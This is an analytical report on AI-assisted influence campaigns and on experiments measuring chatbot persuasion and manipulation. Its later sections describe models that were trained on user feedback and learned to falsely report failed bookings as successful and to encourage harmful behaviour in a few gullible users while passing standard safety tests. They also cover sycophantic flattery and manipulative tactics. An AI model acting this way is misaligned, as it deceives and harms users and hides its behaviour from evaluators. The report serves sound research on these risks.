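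The Iranian network described in the Times also posed as Americans, according to the Israeli news site Walla's *צבא הבוטים החדש* ("The new bot army", 2026). Its country, audience and disguise all match those of the network Meta disrupted. American officials could also have known about the network Meta disrupted, because Meta passed information about it to US law enforcement, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

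There are also reasons for doubt. Meta reported that AI had generated some of the network's content, but it didn't describe agents opening or running the accounts. It did describe automation in the Israeli case. Meta traced the network to "actors in Iran" without naming the government. Thirty-five accounts seems few for a campaign run by agents, though the Times' figure of thousands covers all the groups together and Meta counted only accounts on its own platforms. Iran is also the source of many such networks. Meta disclosed three in this report alone, and the other two targeted African countries and Azerbaijan.

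The two campaigns may well be the same, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. Either way, we have no evidence that autonomous agents attracted the 79,400 followers. If the campaigns are different, nobody has reported autonomous agents in the one with those followers. If they are the same, two sets of investigators described the AI's role very differently, and Meta's figures still don't show how many followers the agents attracted.

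### OpenAI's false fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers two cases that involved less autonomy and got further, a Russian operation that the company named Dark Clark and an Iranian one that it named Bogus Bylines.

Dark Clark is named after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led a think tank called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to discuss wages, hiring and firing at the centre, which convinced OpenAI that they were running it. The centre's employees in Latin America apparently didn't know that they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that these employees produced much of the original research in the centre's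 60-plus articles.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it.

The campaign itself relied on familiar forms of deception. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. The operators also said they had posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

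OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted. The operators' own reports are poor evidence for that rating, because they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also claimed credit for a false story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman notes that the story had previously been linked to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the same organisation as the Wagner mercenaries. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the operators belonged to Politology or were boasting about other people's work. The news stories and official denials are better evidence, since other people can check them. The claim that schools obeyed the email and sent back photographs comes only from the operators.

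Dark Clark and the International Burke Institute appear to be separate operations, though they could share a sponsor. The Burke Institute was a fake Israeli think tank promoted by a Russian network that Meta removed after a tip from OpenAI. Johnson quotes OpenAI as saying that the Social Research Center's staff wrote most of its material themselves, unlike another Russia-linked think tank OpenAI had recently exposed. The Burke Institute mainly copied its articles, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 that investigators checked on its website came from elsewhere on the internet. The institute also targeted Western audiences rather than Latin America. Meta and OpenAI described the same Burke operation, so their two reports count as one case.

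The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT to polish English articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to draft pitches to editors in the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. It rated the articles Category Four and a separate effort to post comments Category Two.

Category Four is meant for material that mainstream media pick up, so the articles' rating may be too high. One of the outlets was the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Bot Mutiny notes that staff don't review posts there before publication, so an article there doesn't show that the operators fooled an editor, though some of the articles in other outlets may.

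### More autonomy has not meant more reach

The cases can now be set side by side.

| Case | Highest level of autonomy supported | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | AI writes, mostly internal reports | Category Five |
| Bogus Bylines | AI writes articles, pitches and comments | Category Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Burke Institute | AI writes posts and creates personas | Lower end of Category Three |
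| Iranian meme accounts removed by Meta | AI writes some of the content | About 79,400 Instagram followers |
| Israeli for-hire network removed by Meta | AI runs a fixed pipeline | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Page followers |
| IntelEye | AI adapts within a plan, by the company's account | Little success, by the company's account |
| Iranian and Chinese campaigns in the Times | AI adapts within a plan, according to US officials | Part of a total of thousands of fake accounts, which is not an audience |

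None of these cases shows an AI setting the plan. To show that, investigators would need something like a record of an agent switching audiences without being told to. Some operators are moving towards more automation, though. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, both of which are parts of a fixed pipeline.

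The operation with the widest reach used AI for some of the most routine work. Seven cases selected by companies and journalists can't establish a trend, but OpenAI saw a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years. Operations that got content into real news outlets tended to reach a wider audience than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Unlike a new account, a newspaper already has readers who trust it.

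Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, made much the same point in 2024, telling a reporter in a story carried by KQED that AI didn't solve the main problem of distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it found. Dark Clark did reach a wider public, but by hiring researchers and fooling journalists.

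Autonomy may matter more in future. Pitching articles to editors under seven names is repetitive work that depends on reading the replies, and an agent could plausibly take it over. That would let operators automate the method that has worked best for them so far, but none of these cases shows anyone doing it yet.

### Followers, views, engagement and changed minds

The reach figures in these cases measure different things, and none of them measures persuasion.

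Follower counts are the most common measure of reach and the easiest to misread. A network run from France and Spain, probably on behalf of Russian individuals, had about 184,200 followers on its Facebook Pages when Meta removed it. It had spent about $21,400 on advertising, some of it on patriotic ads without political content, and then put political posts in the feeds of people who had followed for the patriotic content. The count doesn't show how many of them saw those posts. Follower counts can also include fake accounts.

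Views are closer to what an operator wants, though a view may only mean that someone scrolled past a post. OpenAI reported that the Burke Institute's typical social media posts got few views, even though Telegram channels connected with the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta recorded only about 200 followers for the operation's Facebook Pages and another 200 on Instagram, after about $6,400 of ad spending.

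Engagement shows that people reacted only if the accounts involved are real. The Israeli network posted automated comments to inflate its engagement. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the Iranian meme accounts had "meaningful but limited" engagement and "moderate" reach, which is more than most state-backed campaigns achieve. The operators also messaged prominent political figures and news outlets to propose joint posts, but none of those attempts succeeded. Bogus Bylines did get its articles published, but Johnson reports that they often drew few comments or reactions.

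No one knows whether any of these campaigns changed people's minds. Meta and OpenAI reported on accounts, articles and audiences, but did not survey the people who saw the campaigns. A high Breakout rating doesn't show whether minds changed either. The Bolivian government's denial that it was about to cut off the water shows that officials thought the rumour worth answering, but not how many people in La Paz believed the recording or whether anyone stored water because of it. To find that out, researchers would have to compare people who heard the recording with similar people who didn't.

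## How far can an AI change what one person believes or does?

Investigators of a live campaign can count its followers, but they rarely learn what those followers would have thought without it. Experimenters can estimate this for their participants by randomly choosing which of them talk to the AI. Any later difference in average opinion between those who did and those who didn't comes from either the conversation or chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

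Recent experiments involving more than 120,000 people in total show that a conversation with an AI lasting less than ten minutes can shift political opinions, get people to sign petitions and make a conspiracy theory seem more believable. It is much less clear how often this would happen to people who were not paid to take part.

### What makes a model persuasive

The largest test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom.

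Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The treatment group then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end, so an effect of 10 percentage points means that the treatment group's average was 10 points higher than the control group's. It doesn't mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides, since everyone might have moved a little or a few people could have moved a lot.

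The effect averaged 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a single 200-word message.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to see what increased the effect.

| Change | Extra effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
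| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Picking each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, in open-weight models | 2.32 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in their post-training, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Even their smaller estimate for a tenfold increase depends heavily on models they had tuned in the same way. Among commercial models, whose developers use different methods, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

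The researchers also tried their own post-training. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need the largest models or the permission of the companies that make them. Training the chatbot to imitate successful conversations brought no measurable gain.

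Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared, adding no more than one point in any version. The models received each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in the later studies also details such as age, education and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a short questionnaire provides much less information than the 52,000 private messages that the MEK-linked network analysed, and these experiments don't show how much an agent could influence someone who had confided in it for a year.

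Telling the AI to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction, though campaigners think well of both techniques. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

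A plausible explanation is that few people have thought hard about most of the 707 political issues. A relevant fact they hadn't heard could shift many people's views, whatever their age or party, and a language model can supply such facts faster than any human canvasser.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Many of these claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one.

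To see how far persuasion could go, the researchers selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, training and instructions. These moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical conversation.

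The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If he is right, an operator who wants only to persuade has no particular need to lie, but also has little reason to check whether the model's claims are true.

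A month after the conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. The researchers didn't test how long the other models' effects lasted, so nobody knows whether the most persuasive conversations also had the longest-lasting effects.

### Voters in three countries

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's views of presidential candidates. About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

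The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the countries' 2025 elections, and the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the US because Americans' opinions of Trump were already settled. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a further experiment that fits this explanation. The effects also reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, on which fewer voters would have had fixed views.

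As in the British study, the chatbots' persuasiveness depended heavily on facts and evidence. They became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, and were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. The chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though every chatbot had instructions to be truthful.

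### Newer models and human competitors

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Their percentage points measure the increase in the share of people who took the position the chatbot argued for.

In the first of their two experiments, some participants watched a campaign-style video, 30 to 60 seconds long, of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Compared with an unrelated video, it raised support by 13.5 points, while conversations with the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points. An earlier experiment by the same group, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The newer comparison favours the chatbots in one respect, because participants gave the conversations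 more time and effort than the video. A typical conversation ran to seven turns, with over 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can show a short video to millions of people who never asked for it, but it can't make them talk to a chatbot.

In the second experiment, run in November 2025 and covering two issues, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. All four models shifted participants' views, which matters more than their order because the uncertainty around these averages is wide.

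Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction that had worked best in the British study, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. The advantage of fact-heavy argument may therefore hold only for some models. Without the instruction, GPT-5 more often urged people to do something, such as call a politician, and people changed their minds more in conversations with more of these appeals. This doesn't show that the appeals caused the changes, because a model may suggest action after the person has already started to agree.

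A person who can reply in the same chat window, and has a reason to try hard, is a fairer human competitor than a video. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) set up such a contest in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions for money. A partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice might not help.

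Quiz takers chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude pushed it and 85.1% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude pushed it and 35.4% when a human did. Some would have got those questions wrong anyway, so the gap of about ten points between Claude and the human persuaders is more useful than either figure alone. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, and professional fraudsters or campaigners might have done better.

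Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues think that people comply less once they have seen that the AI is unreliable. This effect could limit agents with lasting identities, which need people to believe them for months. But people may notice unreliability more easily in a quiz with right answers than in a conversation about politics or loneliness.

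### From opinions to actions

An operator often wants people to do something, such as vote, donate or turn up to a rally. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people to act, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The control group also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral subject.

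A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used new persuasion strategies. People also gave the organisation slightly more of a bonus payment, about eight pence on average.

The approach that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between how much a method changed opinions and how much it increased signing. But they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, and the eight had similar effects on signing, so they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

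One likely reason for the mismatch is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The Internet Research Agency's posts also went largely to people who agreed with them, which is a poor way to change minds but might be a reasonable way to get supporters to act. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and the study doesn't show that a chatbot could get the same people to do anything demanding or dangerous.

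### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction lasted. The same method might also persuade people of false beliefs, although many readers took the result as a hopeful one about the power of evidence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and a model with permission to lie argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the team had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.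 With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, because the model attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations when asked to.

Large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Promotion mostly made a theory seem somewhat more likely, while debunking led a smaller number of people to abandon it. Participants still rated the model that promoted theories as more informative and less adversarial.

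The team then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the effect of promotion fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try, and it often argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect shows the limits of checking individual claims, because a model can mislead by choosing true statements that sound suspicious and leaving out the context.

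The effect varied greatly among newer models. Belief in the theory rose by 23.2 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, by 20.9 with Grok 4 and by 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, because that model usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't argue for such a theory, but an operator can still use a different model, or an open-weight one with the safeguards removed.

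Two further results are more reassuring. After the experiment, a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, and participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. Promoting the theory also had little effect on what participants said they would share when they drafted social media posts about it, while debunking it had a large effect. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. But the correction came immediately, from a system that could address every false claim, and someone whom an agent misleads in a private chat might never receive one.

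### Manipulation in nine experiments

None of these studies isolates manipulation, because a person who changes their mind after hearing good evidence counts the same as one who gives in to fear. In the Google DeepMind study that supplied the distinction between propensity and efficacy, Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

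The researchers divided participants into three groups. In the explicit steering group, the model had a hidden goal and was told to pursue it with manipulative tactics. In the non-explicit group, it had the same sort of goal but was told not to deceive and wasn't told to manipulate. The control group read a one-sided set of cards and didn't talk to an AI.

In the policy experiments, participants discussed a national issue such as facial recognition by the police. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to speak to an adviser and whether to stake a small bonus on their decision. In the health experiments, participants chose between two invented food supplements and could consult a health adviser or give up some of their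 bonus for a trial supply. Participants believed the money was at stake, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who had opposed the model's goal crossed the midpoint of the scale, and as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already supported the goal moved further towards it. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

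| Domain | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Signed or sought advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups more often than cards | Both AI groups more often than cards | Both AI groups more often than cards | None |
| Finance | Explicit most often, then non-explicit, then cards | Both AI groups more often than cards | None | Both AI groups more often than cards |
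| Health | Non-explicit less often than cards | Explicit more often than the other two groups | None | None |

The AI did best in finance and worst in health. This may partly be because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive and left the AI less room to outperform them. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safeguards made it cautious. The results therefore don't establish that people are generally easier to manipulate about money than about health.

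Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and America showed no significant difference. In policy and health, Indians were more likely to sign, seek advice or commit money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. In policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. These comparisons don't show that Indians are more vulnerable to AI, because they measure how often people in each country changed their beliefs or acted, not how much more often they did so with the AI than with the cards. They are still a good reason to test models outside the West.

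### Why more manipulation didn't mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity only in the policy experiments. They used another AI model to search the conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The second figure is worrying because nobody had asked for manipulation. The model used these tactics more than three times as often under explicit steering, but the two AI groups didn't differ significantly on any policy outcome.

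One reason a combined count of the model's tactics predicts little could be that some were associated with success and others with failure. People were less likely to adopt the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings and sources of information. These correlations don't establish cause and effect. A model might try guilt mainly on people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

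Another likely reason is that most of the effect came from giving people reasons and answering their objections, so extra manipulation would have added little. Under non-explicit steering, more than 90% of replies contained none of the eight tactics, and the conversations still changed minds more often than the cards did. A safety test that counts only manipulative tactics could therefore miss a highly persuasive model.

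The stakes in these experiments had to be low, because no ethical experiment could deliberately cause significant harm. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques when they cause or are likely to cause such harm. None of the experiments attempted what a fraud ring does when it spends weeks on one frightened person.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

The experiments differ from a covert campaign in several ways, and attention is probably the most important. Nearly all participants were paid, while someone scrolling through a feed has no such reason to stay. In the British political study, participants could have stopped after two turns without losing money but continued for an average of seven. Many of them seem to have found the conversation interesting, though they had already agreed to do a survey.

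An AI's effect on an electorate depends on how many voters talk to it as well as how far it moves each one. As a rough illustration, suppose that a conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 4 of those points remain after a month. If one voter in a hundred has such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate will be 0.04 points different a month later. A campaign aimed at undecided voters in a close race could matter more than this suggests, but it would first have to find them and get them talking. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from their petition experiments that the main bottleneck may be reaching people and getting them to engage, which the documented influence operations also struggled to do.

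Participants in most of the political experiments also knew that they were talking to an AI, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that those in the three-country voter study knew it would try to persuade them. An agent that hid this might be more persuasive, because people wouldn't be on their guard. The evidence so far suggests that knowing it's an AI makes less difference than one might expect. Waldron describes another experiment in which an AI's arguments still weakened conspiracy beliefs among participants who thought it was a human expert. Neither that experiment nor the quiz tested an agent that had posed as a friend for months.

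The experiments also left out opposing arguments. In an election, a voter who hears a chatbot's case for one candidate will also hear from relatives, newspapers and the other side, which may have chatbots of its own. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments, which suggests that a quick correction can undo much of the damage. An operator may therefore have most success with people who have few others to talk to.

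Field experiments could show how these differences balance out, but to test covert persuasion, researchers would have to hide the AI's involvement and manipulate people who never agreed to take part. Operators of covert campaigns are not held back by this concern, but they have little reason to publish their results.

The best-known attempt took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts there for several months. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, although the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-generated text. Some comments used invented life stories, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers also used a model to guess personal details,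 such as age and political views, from the other person's earlier posts. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

A draft of the results had already circulated. Forum members can give an award to a comment that changes their view, and according to the draft, the AI comments won these awards at three to six times the human rate. If this result were reliable, it would be the strongest evidence yet that hidden AI accounts can be more persuasive than people in an ordinary online discussion.

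The figure deserves little weight. The study never went through peer review, and outsiders can't check the data. The researchers randomly assigned different kinds of AI comment to posts, but the human comments came from members who chose what to answer and how much effort to make. The awards show what people were willing to say in public soon after reading a reply, not whether they still thought so a month later. People also come to this forum to have their opinions challenged, which makes them unusual targets. Where a comment relied on an invented trauma, nobody can tell how much of its success came from the AI's argument and how much from the reader's sympathy.

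## What do AI systems learn from audiences and from planted content?

In the persuasion experiments, an AI influenced a person, but the reverse can also happen. People's clicks, purchases and ratings can shape how a model behaves, and an outsider can publish false articles in the hope that a chatbot will find and repeat them.

### Testing messages on an audience

The simplest way to learn from an audience is an A/B test. A campaign shows two versions of a message to similar groups of people and keeps the one that gets more responses.

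Suppose a campaign against the closure of a hospital shows each version to 20,000 people. Version A gets 400 clicks, a response rate of 2.0%, and version B gets 480, a rate of 2.4%. To check whether luck could explain the gap, the campaign divides it by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. The two versions together have a response rate of 2.2%, so the calculation is:

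z = (0.024 − 0.020) / √(0.022 × 0.978 × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000)) ≈ 2.7

If the two versions were equally good at getting clicks, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a hundred tests, so the campaign can be fairly confident that B is better at it.

The calculation doesn't account for whether B is true. If B won because its writer invented a closing date for the hospital, the campaign would keep the invented date and build the next version on it. A real closing date might have done just as well, but the test selects for response, so the campaign keeps true claims only when they increase it.

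The test also needs a lot of real viewers. With 200 views for each version, the same response rates would give a z-score of about 0.3, which is too small to distinguish from chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the campaign would need about 21,000 views per version. For a much larger difference, such as 2% against 4%, it would need about 1,100 views per version.

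Many of the documented influence operations couldn't meet even the lower figure. The fake Burke Institute had about 400 followers on Facebook and Instagram combined.

Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms with enough feedback may run "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions at machine speed. A million tests like the one above would take 40 billion views. Faster software can't make people see the posts sooner, so a swarm would have to look for bigger differences between versions or learn from feedback more informative than clicks, such as replies. It could also practise on an artificial audience, as researchers have already done.

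### Three simulated markets

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one. The researchers then trained the writing model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. (Hackenburg's team used a related idea when they trained a model to score replies for persuasiveness, but they learned from conversations with real people.)

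Finally, the researchers had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other problems. These are the results for text feedback.

| Market | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
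| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but false claims became more common in three of these four cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the article's death toll from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou call this disinformation, but nothing shows that the model knew its claims were false, so misinformation may be the better word.

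The study's best-known figures make the trade-off look larger and neater than it was. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Both pairs mix results from models trained in different ways, and in the election pair the vote gain comes from Llama while the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. The "increase in sales" is the margin above an even split in head-to-head contests. The 14.0% rise in deception amounts to about three extra misleading pitches in 1,024.

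For social media, the summary uses figures from a single trained model, Qwen, which gained 7.5 points while its rate of disinformation rose by 188.6%. Llama's rate fell by 28.9% under the same training, so the increase isn't inevitable.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Product misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased, as they had with the biographies, but disinformation in the election messages didn't change on average. The effect on disinformation therefore depended on the kind of audience, as one would expect if the models were learning what each audience rewards.

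A test with real people supports part of the result. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its success rate with simulated customers. Training on an artificial audience can therefore make a message more appealing to humans. However, participants only stated a preference and didn't spend any money, and the test doesn't show that the false claims caused that preference.

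The effect probably arises because the simulated customers saw only the two pitches and couldn't check them against the product description, so the model wasn't penalised for inventing details. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out to be leather. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrication in this way, which would weaken the effect. It would probably weaken less in politics, where voters can't take back a vote and may never discover that a claim was false.

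OpenAI's systems rejected the researchers' attempt to train an OpenAI model on the election material, but did not block training on the sales or social media material.

### Learning whom to deceive

An A/B test finds the message that works best on average, but a model in conversation can learn to treat different people differently.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users with problems such as drug addiction gave good ratings when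 the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, so it learned to encourage it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the addiction setting respond well to harmful encouragement. Their profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

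Neither of two obvious remedies worked well. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model began talking people out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This avoided admitting the failure, and the filter was less likely to catch it than a lie.

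The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of users whose feedback is easy to game. It can't measure how often real people would reward bad behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

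The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings are a probable but unproven cause.

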